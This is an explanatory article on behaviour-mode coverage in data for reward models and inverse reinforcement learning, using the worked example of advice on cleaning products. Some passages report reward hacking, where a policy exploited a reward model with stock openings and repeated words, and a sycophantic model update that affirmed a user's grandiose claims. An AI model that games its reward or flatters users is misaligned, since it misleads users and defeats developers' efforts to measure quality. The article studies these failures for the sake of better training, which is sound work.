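# Coverage of distinct behaviour modes in the data that trains reward models

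## What a behaviour mode is, and why a reward model needs to see more than one

A reward model is a learned function that takes a request and a response and returns a number, higher for a better response. Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude fit this function to human judgements. People write good responses or pick the better of two, and an algorithm searches for scores that agree with what they did. The developers then use the reward model to score far more new responses than people could read, and adjust the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely.

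Problems arise when a request has several good answers that differ in kind, because the human examples often show only one or two of them. The reward model still scores the others, along with bad answers that nobody thought to include. Coverage is how well the examples represent the responses the model will later have to score.

### From demonstrations to a trained model

A language model first learns from a very large body of writing to predict how a passage continues, so it may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the three steps that OpenAI used in 2022 to turn such a model into InstructGPT, and that other developers later adopted.

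1. People write demonstrations. A demonstration is an example of good behaviour, usually one response to one prompt (the text that the user sends). Training makes the words of each demonstration more probable. About 10,000 examples were enough for this step.
2. The model generates two or more responses to the same prompt, which form the candidate set, and a person marks the better one. Each such judgement is a preference comparison. OpenAI gathered comparisons on 33,000 prompts and fitted the reward model to them. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number.
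3. The language model, which in this step goes by the name of policy, generates fresh responses to another 31,000 prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards the responses that scored well.

A policy is a probability distribution: for each prompt *x* it gives every possible response *y* some chance of appearing. The last step looks for the policy π that does best on

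$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, normally the model after training on demonstrations. The developers choose β, and the smaller it is, the further the policy can move from π_ref to raise its score.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), a statistical survey with the same main title as Lambert's book, explains that comparisons came into use because people often find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one. Inverse reinforcement learning does without comparisons and infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* by Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) describes it as closely related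 to reward modelling and notes that the literature on human feedback seldom mentions it.

Training recipes have grown since 2022. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million demonstrations and a million preference pairs, by Lambert's account. It then added a round of reinforcement learning in which a program checked the answers. Such checks are now standard for mathematics and code. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that preference reward models remain valuable for open-ended tasks, where no program can verify quality and no list of criteria fully captures it. Giving safety advice to a worried member of the public is one such task.

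### How a choice becomes a score

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supplies the link between a person's choice and a pair of scores. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance. A lead of one point gives 73 per cent and a lead of two points 88 per cent. To fit the reward model, the algorithm minimises the average of this loss over all the comparisons, where *y_c* is the response that the person chose and *y_r* the one they rejected:

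$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the chosen and rejected responses have equal scores, 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points higher, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a given prompt doesn't change the loss, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to that prompt.

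In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what this procedure guarantees. If human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model is flexible enough to express them, and the data is unlimited, then minimising the loss recovers the true preference probabilities, but only for pairs of responses that occur together in the data. The loss does not cover responses that no labeller saw, so the reward model infers their scores from what it has learned about other responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, describes that inference as "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data".

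### Behaviour modes, and four answers about cleaning products

A behaviour mode is a cluster of responses or action sequences that handle a task in the same basic way. Surface similarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for two responses to belong to the same mode.

Deciding whether two responses share a mode is harder than the definition suggests. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) point out that methods based on wording can mistake a paraphrase for a new solution, while using a second language model as a judge costs money for every response and makes the number of modes depend on the judge. They avoid both problems by using tasks that a program can check. For each response, the program returns either "failure" or the identity of the solution, and two responses share a mode exactly when the identities match. Someone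 still has to decide what counts as a different solution. In their graph-colouring task, each valid answer is a mode, while in their arithmetic puzzle, each route to the same answer is a mode.

No such program exists for most advice, so people have to group the responses by judging which differences matter. One workable test is whether swapping one response for the other would change what the user does next.

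Suppose a user asks which cleaning products must not be mixed, and competent writers answer in one of three ways, in the invented proportions below. A fourth answer is possible, but no competent writer would give it.

| Response | What it does | Share among good writers | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lists the hazards with reasons, such as bleach with ammonia or bleach with acids | 70% | Yes |
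| B | First asks what the user has at home | 25% | Yes |
| C | Gives one short rule and a poison-control contact | 5% | Yes |
| D | Reassures the user, falsely, that household cleaners are too weak to do harm | 0% | No |

The shares measure how often writers choose each approach, not how good it is. C may well be the best of the three for somebody already coughing over a bucket.

d'Aliberti and colleagues measure the spread of correct answers by the chance that two of them, picked at random, belong to different modes. With shares of 70, 25 and 5 per cent that chance is 1 − (0.70² + 0.25² + 0.05²), or about 0.45; an even split over three modes would give 0.67. Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's outputs on one or a few of the available modes, which drives the figure towards zero. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) stresses that the responses lost in this way can be just as valid as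 those that survive, with comparable rewards.

### Prompts, responses and people

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give coverage an exact form. Let μ be the distribution of responses in the data and π a policy that the reward model may have to grade. The data cover the policy if the ratio

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

stays below some fixed limit for every prompt and response. Applied to whole modes instead of exact texts, the ratio is easy to work out for the cleaning question. Against data with shares of 70, 25 and 5 per cent, a policy that always answers in mode A has a largest ratio of 1.4. For a policy that always answers in mode C it is 20. If the data contain no C at all, the ratio is infinite, as it is for any policy that sometimes produces D.

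How much coverage a developer needs depends on the training method. Some methods adjust the policy directly from a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model. Song and colleagues prove that these methods can fail unless the ratio is bounded for every possible policy. Reinforcement learning on fresh samples needs a bound only for policies close to the reference model, because the penalty keeps the policy close to it. That bound can still be very large, because a policy can stay close on average while making a previously rare response far more likely.

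This kind of coverage concerns the range of responses to a single prompt, and is easily confused with the number of prompts. A dataset might hold ten thousand safety questions, about cleaning, medicines, wiring and ladders, but show only one mode for each because it has one careful answer per question. *Escaping the Mode Lottery* (Amin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) treats prompts and responses as separate statistical resources. More prompts reduce uncertainty about what users will ask, while more responses to the same prompt reduce uncertainty about the range of ways to answer it but don't help with questions missing from the data. The "lottery" is the practice of keeping a single response per prompt, which leaves it partly to chance which valid mode the model learns from.

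Adding labellers does not add responses either. MultiPref, a preference dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) uses in its experiments, has 5,323 prompts and 10,461 distinct responses, or about two per prompt. Each item has four annotations, from a pool of 227 crowdworkers. Four annotations make the verdict on a pair more reliable, but they give no direct information about a third way of answering. Even forty would not help if both responses were versions of A, which is more likely when they come from one model, because such responses tend to resemble each other.

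Disagreement between annotators is a separate matter. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes preference labels as judgements that people make under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity, so two reasonable annotators may differ. A parent with a toddler may want C where a chemistry teacher wants A. When a reward model is fitted to pooled labels for a single pair, the Bradley-Terry gap grows wide if everyone prefers A to B and shrinks to zero if half prefer each. The score doesn't show why the gap is zero, since everyone may find A and B equally good, or two camps may each dislike the other's favourite. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that such a model cannot tell cases where everyone agrees from cases where opinion is evenly split, which seems too strong for a single pair.

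Agreement between labellers therefore doesn't show that a dataset covers the different behaviour modes. Labellers can all prefer A to B in a dataset that contains no C, and they can disagree when the dataset contains all four responses.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It has two directions, and they punish different mistakes. Write *p* for the target distribution and *q* for the model's:

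$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\qquad\quad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The forward divergence averages over responses drawn from the target, so it is infinite if the model gives no probability to a mode that the target contains. The reverse divergence averages over the model's own responses. A mode that the model never produces therefore adds exactly zero to it, as *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, sets out term by term. The reverse divergence is infinite if the model produces any response that the target rules out.

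The target here is the good writers' mixture of A, B and C. A model that always answers in mode A has a reverse divergence of only 0.36, but its forward divergence is infinite because it misses B and C. A model that produces A, B, C and D each a quarter of the time has a forward divergence of 0.64, but its reverse divergence is infinite because D is not in the target.

Textbooks accordingly label forward KL "mode covering" and reverse KL "mode seeking". GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that these labels hold only when the model is too restricted to match the target, as when a single bell curve is fitted to a target with two peaks. If the model is flexible enough, minimising either KL will bring it close to the target, provided that the algorithm finds the best solution. The penalty in the third training step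 is a reverse KL, because the reference model is *p* and the policy is *q*.

### Two ways for a gap in the data to do harm

A gap can cost users a good answer. Suppose that the reference model produces A, B and C in the writers' proportions, but that the comparisons never included C. In the pairs that the labellers did see, the fuller answer usually won, so the reward model has come to favour length. It gives A and B equal scores and puts C half a point lower. GX-Chen and colleagues restate the exact solution of the penalised objective, in which each response ends up with a probability proportional to

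$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With β at 0.1, scoring half a point lower divides C's odds by *e*⁵, or about 148, so its share drops from one response in 20 to about one in 2,800. Weaker penalties make the drop far larger. In their own example, with β at 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 between two responses that began equally likely leaves one 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Correct scores don't always protect a mode, because reinforcement learning can also concentrate on one of several answers that earn the same reward. d'Aliberti and colleagues saw the number of Python problems that a small model solved in more than one way fall from 73 of 128 to as few as 22.

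A gap in coverage can also promote a bad answer. Suppose the rejected responses in the data were all rude, garbled or off the subject. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that comparisons against obviously bad responses may teach a reward model coarse preferences about format and refusal but not subtle truthfulness. Response D is polite, fluent and on the subject. If the reference model produces it once in a thousand times and the reward model scores it half a point above the others, its share rises to 13 per cent with β at 0.1. With a lead of a full point, its share rises to 96 per cent.

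The presence of D is an easier error to notice than the absence of C. A developer who reads a sample of the trained model's answers will soon come across D, but will notice that C is missing only if they already knew it was an option.

Real systems have produced errors like D. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so agreeable that it affirmed a user's claim to be both a god and a prophet. Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when they give too much weight to sounding supportive relative to being accurate.

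Baldo and colleagues trained one model on clinical counselling and another on story writing, each with a preference reward model as its only reward, and measured quality with a separate benchmark for each task. The reward model's score kept rising while the counselling benchmark score fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 and the writing score from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end of training, about 60 per cent of the counselling replies opened with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

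Better coverage would probably not have prevented all of this. When Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the bad habits they had found, the policy still exploited it. Some of the habits also can't be seen in a single response. One reply that opens with "Okay" is harmless, and a reward model that scores replies one at a time cannot detect that most of the others open the same way.

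## Collecting demonstrations: counting the modes and deciding how many responses each prompt needs

Gaps in the demonstrations can distort a reward model even when developers fit it only to comparisons. The model trained on the demonstrations usually writes the responses that labellers later compare, so labellers may never see a mode that no demonstrator used. Inverse reinforcement learning is more vulnerable to these gaps because it infers the reward directly from the demonstrations, and it may favour the one mode they contain over others that are just as good.

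Before paying anyone to write demonstrations, a developer has to decide which differences between responses count as separate modes and how many responses to collect for each prompt.

### Deciding what counts as a separate mode

The most direct method is to write the categories down in advance. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sorted tasks into eight types and defined what makes two responses different for each type. Solutions to a maths problem differ if they use different strategies, pieces of creative writing if they vary in plot, genre or setting, and pieces of advice if they offer different views. No variation counts as a difference when a question has one correct answer.

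The researchers then asked 22 people to label 105 pairs of responses as "same" or "different". Half used the taxonomy, and the other half judged only whether a user would find the difference meaningful. The majority verdicts of the two groups correlated at 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is no relation. The verdicts of language models given the taxonomy correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with those of the annotators who worked without it.

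Even good categories can fit some requests badly. The question about cleaning products asks for advice, so the test is whether two responses offer different views. Responses A, B and C don't disagree about any fact, and a strict annotator could put all three in one class. People also find some categories hard to apply. In the same study, annotators agreed 99 per cent of the time on questions with a single answer but 74 per cent on creative writing. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) also reports much better agreement on whether a story was complete than on its genre, tone or style.

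Embeddings remove the need for the categories. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, placing texts on related subjects close together, and a clustering algorithm then groups the neighbours. But all the responses to one prompt are on the same subject, so their embeddings can be close even when the responses differ in other ways. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators rated the similarity of 90 pairs of responses. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with the ratings of meaning, while comparing the responses sentence by sentence with the same embedding model gave 0.606. For ratings of form, such as layout and length, the correlation was 0.140, which is not statistically significant. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but the annotators rated its similarity two out of five.

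The choice of embedding can also change the result. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares essays by people and by language models on the same topics. The average distance between essays is 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models with an embedding trained on meaning, but 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models with one trained on style. For code and mathematics, Amin and colleagues warn that two solutions can share few words and still use the same algorithm, and they suggest comparing what the programs do when run.

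A third approach, used in *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), is to count two responses as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Under this rule, a story retold with new character names counts as the same response. Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs this way and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. It agreed with the human labels on 79 of the other 100. In the trial by Jain and colleagues, the same classifier correlated with human judgement at only 0.60, compared with 0.78 for plain embedding distance.

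*MemBubble* (2026) instead gives a language model all the responses to a question and instructs it to group those that give equivalent answers, ignoring style, tone, length and additional explanation. Those instructions are risky for safety advice. C is valuable to somebody already coughing because it is brief and includes a poison-control contact, but a model following the instructions could easily group it with A. The benefit test also depends on the order of reading. A's list helps a user who has already read C's single rule, but C may add little for someone who read A first.

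Correct judgements about pairs can also fail to produce clear groups. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) explains that a strict standard, under which each response must imply the other, separates long responses that differ only in small details. With a looser standard, X can match Y and Y can match Z even though X doesn't match Z. The paper therefore puts all responses linked by a chain of matches in the same class. Suppose one writer names two hazards and then asks what the user has under the sink. A judge could reasonably match that response with both A and B, and the chain would then merge the two modes.

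None of these methods seems reliable enough to use alone on advice. Embeddings take little compute and can pick out unusual responses in a large pool, but people should decide whether the difference would matter to a user, at least for a sample large enough to check the automatic labels.

### What diversity scores miss

The simplest scores for variety in a set of responses count distinct words or short word sequences, and they can rise even as the responses become more similar in meaning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3, a model with public training data, through each stage of its training. On story prompts, one version's word-variety score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Across 15 tasks, the effective number of different responses in a sample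 of 16 fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

Word counts are still useful for coarse comparisons. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) reports that scores based on words, embeddings and a language-model judge mostly agree about which generation methods produce more variety. They agree less about individual sets of responses, and the word scores are close to their maximum even when the judge rates a set only two or three out of five.

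Wrong answers add variety too, so some loss of diversity is harmless because it comes from removing them. Karouzos and colleagues separated this from the loss of variety among correct answers, using tasks that a program could check. When they counted only correct responses, 83 per cent of the fall in diversity remained on an instruction-following test and 38 per cent on one set of Python problems.

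Responses from a single model are much more alike than responses from different people. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.857 among responses from one model and 0.657 among responses from different people. The model's responses were more alike in all 13 languages tested, and the gap remained with a different embedding model and with every response cut to 500 characters.

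Using several models to write demonstrations helps somewhat. Qiu and colleagues compared models released between 2024 and 2026 and found that newer models repeated themselves more but differed more from one another on most of the measures that changed. The models differed most in how they opened and closed a response, their use of headings and their vocabulary. They differed least in overall meaning, so a mixed pool may contain fewer modes than its varied wording suggests.

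Adding the dangerous response D would raise the diversity score, so maximum diversity isn't the goal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) instead measures models against a human target. It uses the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt match. The model's collision probability is divided by the human one, so 1 is the human level and 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as humans.

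The collision probability is the chance that two answers belong to the same mode, and for the good writers' answers to the cleaning question it is 0.555. If a model always answers in mode A, the ratio of its collision probability to the writers' is 1.8, which is clearly high. But if a model loses only C, and divides its 5 per cent between A and B in proportion, the ratio is 1.10. Because the calculation squares each mode's share, a rare mode hardly affects the result, and a developer who cares about C has to count it separately.

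Skobelev and colleagues' main result comes from training four small models on people's answers to three social surveys. Before training, three of the four had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. With more than about 3,000 examples, all twelve combinations of model and survey came within 10 per cent of the human level. Human demonstrations can evidently restore much variety, though a model could lose a mode only a little rarer than C and still come within 10 per cent. Training on small samples sometimes moved the ratio further from the human level. For the model that started closest to that level, it rose to 2.22 on one survey before recovering.

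### The chance that a mode is missing

If a share *p* of good writers would use a mode, then the chance that none of *n* independent demonstrations contains it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

Each demonstration misses the mode with probability 1 − *p*, and independence allows the probabilities to multiply. For the two less common modes of the cleaning question this gives:

| Demonstrations | Chance that B (25%) is absent | Chance that C (5%) is absent |
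|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 95% |
| 4 | 32% | 81% |
| 10 | 6% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 36% |
| 60 | under 0.01% | 5% |
| 90 | under 0.01% | 1% |

As a rule of thumb, a 95 per cent chance of seeing a mode at least once requires about 3/*p* demonstrations, where *p* is the share of writers who would choose that mode. A mode that one writer in a hundred would choose needs about 300.

The data doesn't show which behaviour modes are missing from it. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that "unseen types are easily mistaken for nonexistent types" and describes how biologists approached the same problem when estimating how many species their samples had missed. They looked at how many species had been seen exactly once. If there are many, the next observation has a good chance of being a new species.

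McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, apply this idea to language-model responses. With *f*₁ modes seen once among *n* responses, the Good-Turing estimate of coverage is

$$1-\frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose that 20 demonstrations contain 14 of mode A, 5 of mode B and 1 of mode C. One mode appears exactly once, so the estimated coverage is 95 per cent, and the next demonstration has about one chance in 20 of showing a new mode. If the 20 were instead 15 of A and 5 of B, no mode would appear exactly once and the estimate would be 100 per cent, even though C is missing. A low estimate is therefore a good reason to collect more demonstrations, but a high estimate from a small sample is weak evidence that every mode has been seen. McCabe and colleagues calculate that ten responses, a common sample size in their field, will probably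 miss at least one mode if more than four exist, assuming that the modes' frequencies fall off in a typical way.

The calculation also assumes that the demonstrations are independent, which they are not when one person writes many of them. If a single writer produces all 20 and always answers in the same mode, C is absent 95 per cent of the time, the same as with one demonstration. The figure falls to 81 per cent with four such writers giving five demonstrations each, and to 36 per cent with 20 different writers. A developer who can collect only 20 demonstrations of a prompt should therefore recruit more writers before asking each for more demonstrations.

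Those writers should also come from different places. *Data for IRL*, an essay on learning human values, argues that a single person or group will leave out values that others hold. Zhang and colleagues themselves wrote eight answers to each of 100 prompts. They all worked or studied at one institution, so they treat the variety in those answers as a lower bound on human diversity.

Collecting sixty demonstrations per prompt is impractical for most developers, because 10,000 demonstrations would cover fewer than 170 prompts. With one demonstration per prompt, C is absent from 95 per cent of prompts. But a thousand similar safety questions would still yield about 50 answers in C's style, and a model may apply the approach it learns from one question to another. Amin and colleagues set out to determine whether to spend money on new prompts or on more responses to the old ones.

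### More prompts or more responses

Their analysis starts from the loss that a model incurs on a demonstration, which is high when the model gives that demonstration a low probability. A developer with *N* prompts and *K* responses to each can average the loss over all *NK* examples, but another sample would give a somewhat different average. The variance of that average is

$$\frac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{N}+\frac{V_{\text{response}}}{NK}$$

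Here *V*_prompt measures how much the typical loss differs from one prompt to another, and *V*_response measures how much the loss differs among responses to the same prompt. The split follows from the law of total variance, which separates variation between groups from variation within them. Collecting more responses per prompt shrinks only the second term and leaves *V*_prompt/*N* unchanged.

Now let a prompt cost *C*_prompt and each response *C*_response. A budget *B* buys *N* = *B*/(*C*_prompt + *K C*_response) prompts. Putting this into the formula gives a variance of

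$$\frac{1}{B}\left(V_{\text{prompt}}+\frac{V_{\text{response}}}{K}\right)\left(C_{\text{prompt}}+K\,C_{\text{response}}\right)$$

When the brackets are multiplied out, two of the four terms don't involve *K*. The other two are

$$V_{\text{prompt}}\,C_{\text{response}}\,K+\frac{V_{\text{response}}\,C_{\text{prompt}}}{K}$$

The first grows with *K*, because money spent on responses no longer buys prompts. The second shrinks, because more responses average out the variation within each prompt. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise:

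$$K^{*}=\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{response}}}{V_{\text{prompt}}}\cdot\frac{C_{\text{prompt}}}{C_{\text{response}}}}$$

For CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, Amin and colleagues measured a variance ratio of 1.102. If a prompt costs ten times as much as a response, *K*\* is the square root of 11.02, or 3.32. The best whole number is three, which cuts the variance by 23 per cent compared with collecting one response per prompt on the same budget. Collecting sixteen would raise the variance by 20 per cent compared with collecting one, because the budget would cover fewer prompts.

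They recommend estimating the variance ratio for a new dataset with a trial of 50 to 100 prompts and 8 to 16 responses per prompt.

The best number of responses per prompt depends heavily on what each response costs. Collecting several is worthwhile when a model generates them for almost nothing, but a careful answer from a human writer costs at least as much as the question. A cost ratio of one lowers *K*\* for CodeContests to 1.05, so for human demonstrations the formula will usually favour one response per prompt and as many prompts as possible.

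*K*\* makes the average loss as stable as the budget allows, but its formula has no term for covering rare modes, which contribute little to that average. With three independent responses per prompt, a mode as rare as C is still missing from 86 per cent of prompts. If leaving C out could hurt someone, the developer should ask some writers for it directly.

### What the experiments found

Amin and colleagues first tested the formula on artificial data. Each prompt was a list of five random numbers, and the correct response was a value computed from them, shifted by −1.5, 0 or +1.5 with equal probability, so every prompt had three valid modes. Each prompt used four units of a 400-unit budget and each response used one, which allowed, for example, 80 prompts with one response each or 20 prompts with sixteen each. The formula gave an optimum of about 5.3 responses per prompt, and test loss in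 the simulation was lowest at six to eight.

They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on four real datasets, using either one or two randomly chosen responses per prompt. The table shows the loss on responses the model had not seen in training.

| Dataset | Variance ratio | *K*\* if a prompt costs ten responses | Loss, one response | Loss, two responses | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
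| CodeContests (programming) | 1.102 | 3.32 | 0.792 | 0.712 | 10.1% |
| Gold (instructions) | 0.751 | 2.74 | 1.556 | 1.515 | 2.6% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 0.136 | 1.17 | 1.052 | 1.038 | 1.3% |
| Nectar (dialogue) | 0.122 | 1.10 | 0.909 | 0.893 | 1.8% |

The two datasets with the highest ratios gained the most, as the theory predicts, but the other two gained in the reverse of the predicted order, and four datasets is a small sample. Every run used the same number of training steps, so longer training doesn't explain the gains.

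These runs did not test the trade-off between prompts and responses, because the developer kept all the prompts and added a second response to each. On a fixed budget, two responses per prompt beat one only if the variance ratio exceeds 2*C*_response/*C*_prompt, or 0.2 at the assumed costs. UltraFeedback and Nectar both fall below that threshold, but their results still improved because no prompts were given up. The real datasets therefore show that an extra response helps, and helps more where responses vary more. The evidence that it can be worth using fewer prompts to get extra responses comes from the simulation.

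On the Gold dataset, the team also raised *K* in steps from 1 to 16 for seven small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The loss fell at every step for every model, by between 0.07 and 0.16 in total. They then drew 16 samples per prompt from each trained model and measured how close the nearest sample came to each unseen response. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this similarity rose from 0.786 to 0.803 and then levelled off. Although training on more responses made this model better at predicting the dataset, its own samples became slightly less varied, with their spread falling from 0.301 to 0.287 over the same range.

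In another experiment, Amin and colleagues tested whether paraphrased prompts can stand in for multiple responses. If a dataset contains the same question in four wordings, each with a different answer, the model is trained on four answers to what is effectively one prompt. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to build a set of 1,000 items, each with four versions of a request and four responses to each version. One prompt with one response gave a loss of 1.691, and one prompt with four responses gave 1.622. Four paraphrases with one distinct response each did about as well, at 1.616. When the four responses were near-duplicates, the loss was 1.630.

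In Amin and colleagues' results, near-duplicate responses gave about four-fifths of the improvement that distinct responses did. This supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that paraphrases help only when they bring in distinct responses. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps from seeing similar content in several wordings. Some of the "paraphrases" are also different requests. For example, the four versions of a prompt for a function that counts the ways to climb a staircase each specify a different algorithm, so the responses show little about which modes an open question would allow.

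### Why keeping the best responses loses modes

A developer whose generator takes little compute to run can produce 64 responses to a prompt and keep a few. The obvious rule, best-of-N selection, keeps the ones that an existing reward model scores highest. Amin and colleagues compared it with random selection and rules that favour variety.

Best-of-N picks responses from the extreme top of the score distribution, so it under-represents modes that score lower on average, and generating more candidates makes this worse. Suppose scores within each mode of the cleaning question have a standard deviation of one point, and the reward model scores C half a point lower on average than A and B. A randomly chosen response is C 5 per cent of the time, but the best of 64 is C about 1.5 per cent of the time, and the best of 1,000 about 0.9 per cent.

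Amin and colleagues prove a stronger version. If one mode is sufficiently more likely than every other to produce very high scores, then as the pool grows, all the retained responses come from that mode. This can happen even with a mode whose average score is lower, if its scores are more widely spread.

On the Gold dataset, keeping 16 of 64 responses by different rules gave these results:

| Rule | Loss on unseen responses | Highest reward among 16 samples | Similarity to unseen responses | Spread of samples |
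|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.441 | 8.30 | 0.803 | 0.287 |
| Highest reward | 1.483 | 11.15 | 0.796 | 0.240 |
| Most diverse | 1.446 | 8.43 | 0.805 | 0.333 |
| Diverse, weighted by reward | 1.449 | 9.28 | 0.807 | 0.286 |

Selection by reward produced the highest rewards, the worst fit and the least variety. With one response per prompt, choosing the highest-scoring response gave a worse fit than choosing one at random on all four datasets. For code, however, training on the two highest-scoring programs per problem gave more spread-out samples than training on two random ones, and the model solved 19 per cent of the test problems within 16 attempts, compared with 17 per cent. The test had only 100 problems, so this is a difference of two problems.

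The diversity rules score a chosen set by how well it represents the whole pool. At each step, the algorithm adds the response that most improves the match between the pool's members and their nearest chosen response. If the similarity measure separates the modes perfectly, the version that ignores reward will pick one response from every mode before it repeats any. Ordinary embeddings don't guarantee this, for the same reasons that embedding clusters are unreliable.

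A rule that rewards only difference can also select a false reassurance such as D, because D differs from the rest. Random selection will keep D as often as the generator produces it. One sensible approach is to reject responses below a minimum standard of safety and accuracy, preferably with human checks, and then choose among the rest at random or for variety. This way, a reward model's preference for long answers doesn't determine which acceptable modes are kept.

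### How far the results carry over to reward models

Amin and colleagues studied supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate demonstrations, and did not train a reward model on the selected responses. The variance formula applies to any loss computed on one response at a time, but the usual reward-model loss is computed on a pair. Four responses to a prompt make six pairs, and each response appears in three of them, so the pairs are not independent examples. More varied demonstrations may still help the reward model by widening the range of responses available for comparison.

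Generated responses also have the gaps of the model that produced them. Random selection is unbiased only with respect to that model's output. If the model never answers in mode C, *p* is zero and no number of samples will include that mode. The tests have the same problem, because the unseen responses come from the same datasets as the training responses. Amin and colleagues note that small, fairly weak language models wrote the responses in Gold.

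Olmo 3 shows that having many demonstrations does not make up for drawing them from few sources. One version learned from about 2.3 million demonstrations written by just two models, and Karouzos and colleagues found that it lost 62 per cent of its diversity of meaning at that stage. A second version started from the first and trained on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. It finished that stage with 38 per cent less diversity than the original model. Because the second version had a different starting point and a different kind of example, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of sources, but it does suggest that some of the lost diversity can be recovered.

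Finally, responses that resemble one another are worth less than their number. If the training signals from any two responses to a prompt have a correlation of ρ, then *K* responses reduce the variance only as much as

$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, sixteen responses are worth four. The same applies to a writer who has settled into a habit, and to a model sampled repeatedly with the same instructions. Drawing responses so that they avoid one another can make the correlation negative and push the effective number above *K*, a technique that also applies to choosing responses for comparison.

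## Inferring a reward from demonstrations: why inverse reinforcement learning tends to settle on one mode

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrations alone, and a developer can then use that function to grade new responses. A demonstration shows that somebody thought a response good enough to write. It gives no direct evidence about responses the writer rejected or never thought of, so every IRL method must make an assumption about them. That assumption largely determines how the reward function scores a mode missing from the data.

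### From an ambiguous problem to a likelihood

The simplest version of IRL looks for a reward function under which no behaviour scores higher than the demonstrated one. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that too many reward functions pass this test. A reward of zero for everything passes, because it makes every behaviour equally good. If all the demonstrations of the cleaning question are lists of hazards (mode A), then a reward for A alone and an equal reward for A, B and C both pass.

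Maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assumes instead that demonstrators choose better responses more often but not always. The probability of a response *y* to a prompt *x* is

$$P_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_r(x)}\,e^{\,r(x,y)}$$

Here *Z*_r(*x*) is the total of *e* to the power of the reward over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. One extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by *e*, or about 2.7. The algorithm then looks for the reward function that makes the *n* demonstrations most probable, by maximising

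$$\ell(r)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_r(y_i\mid x_i)$$

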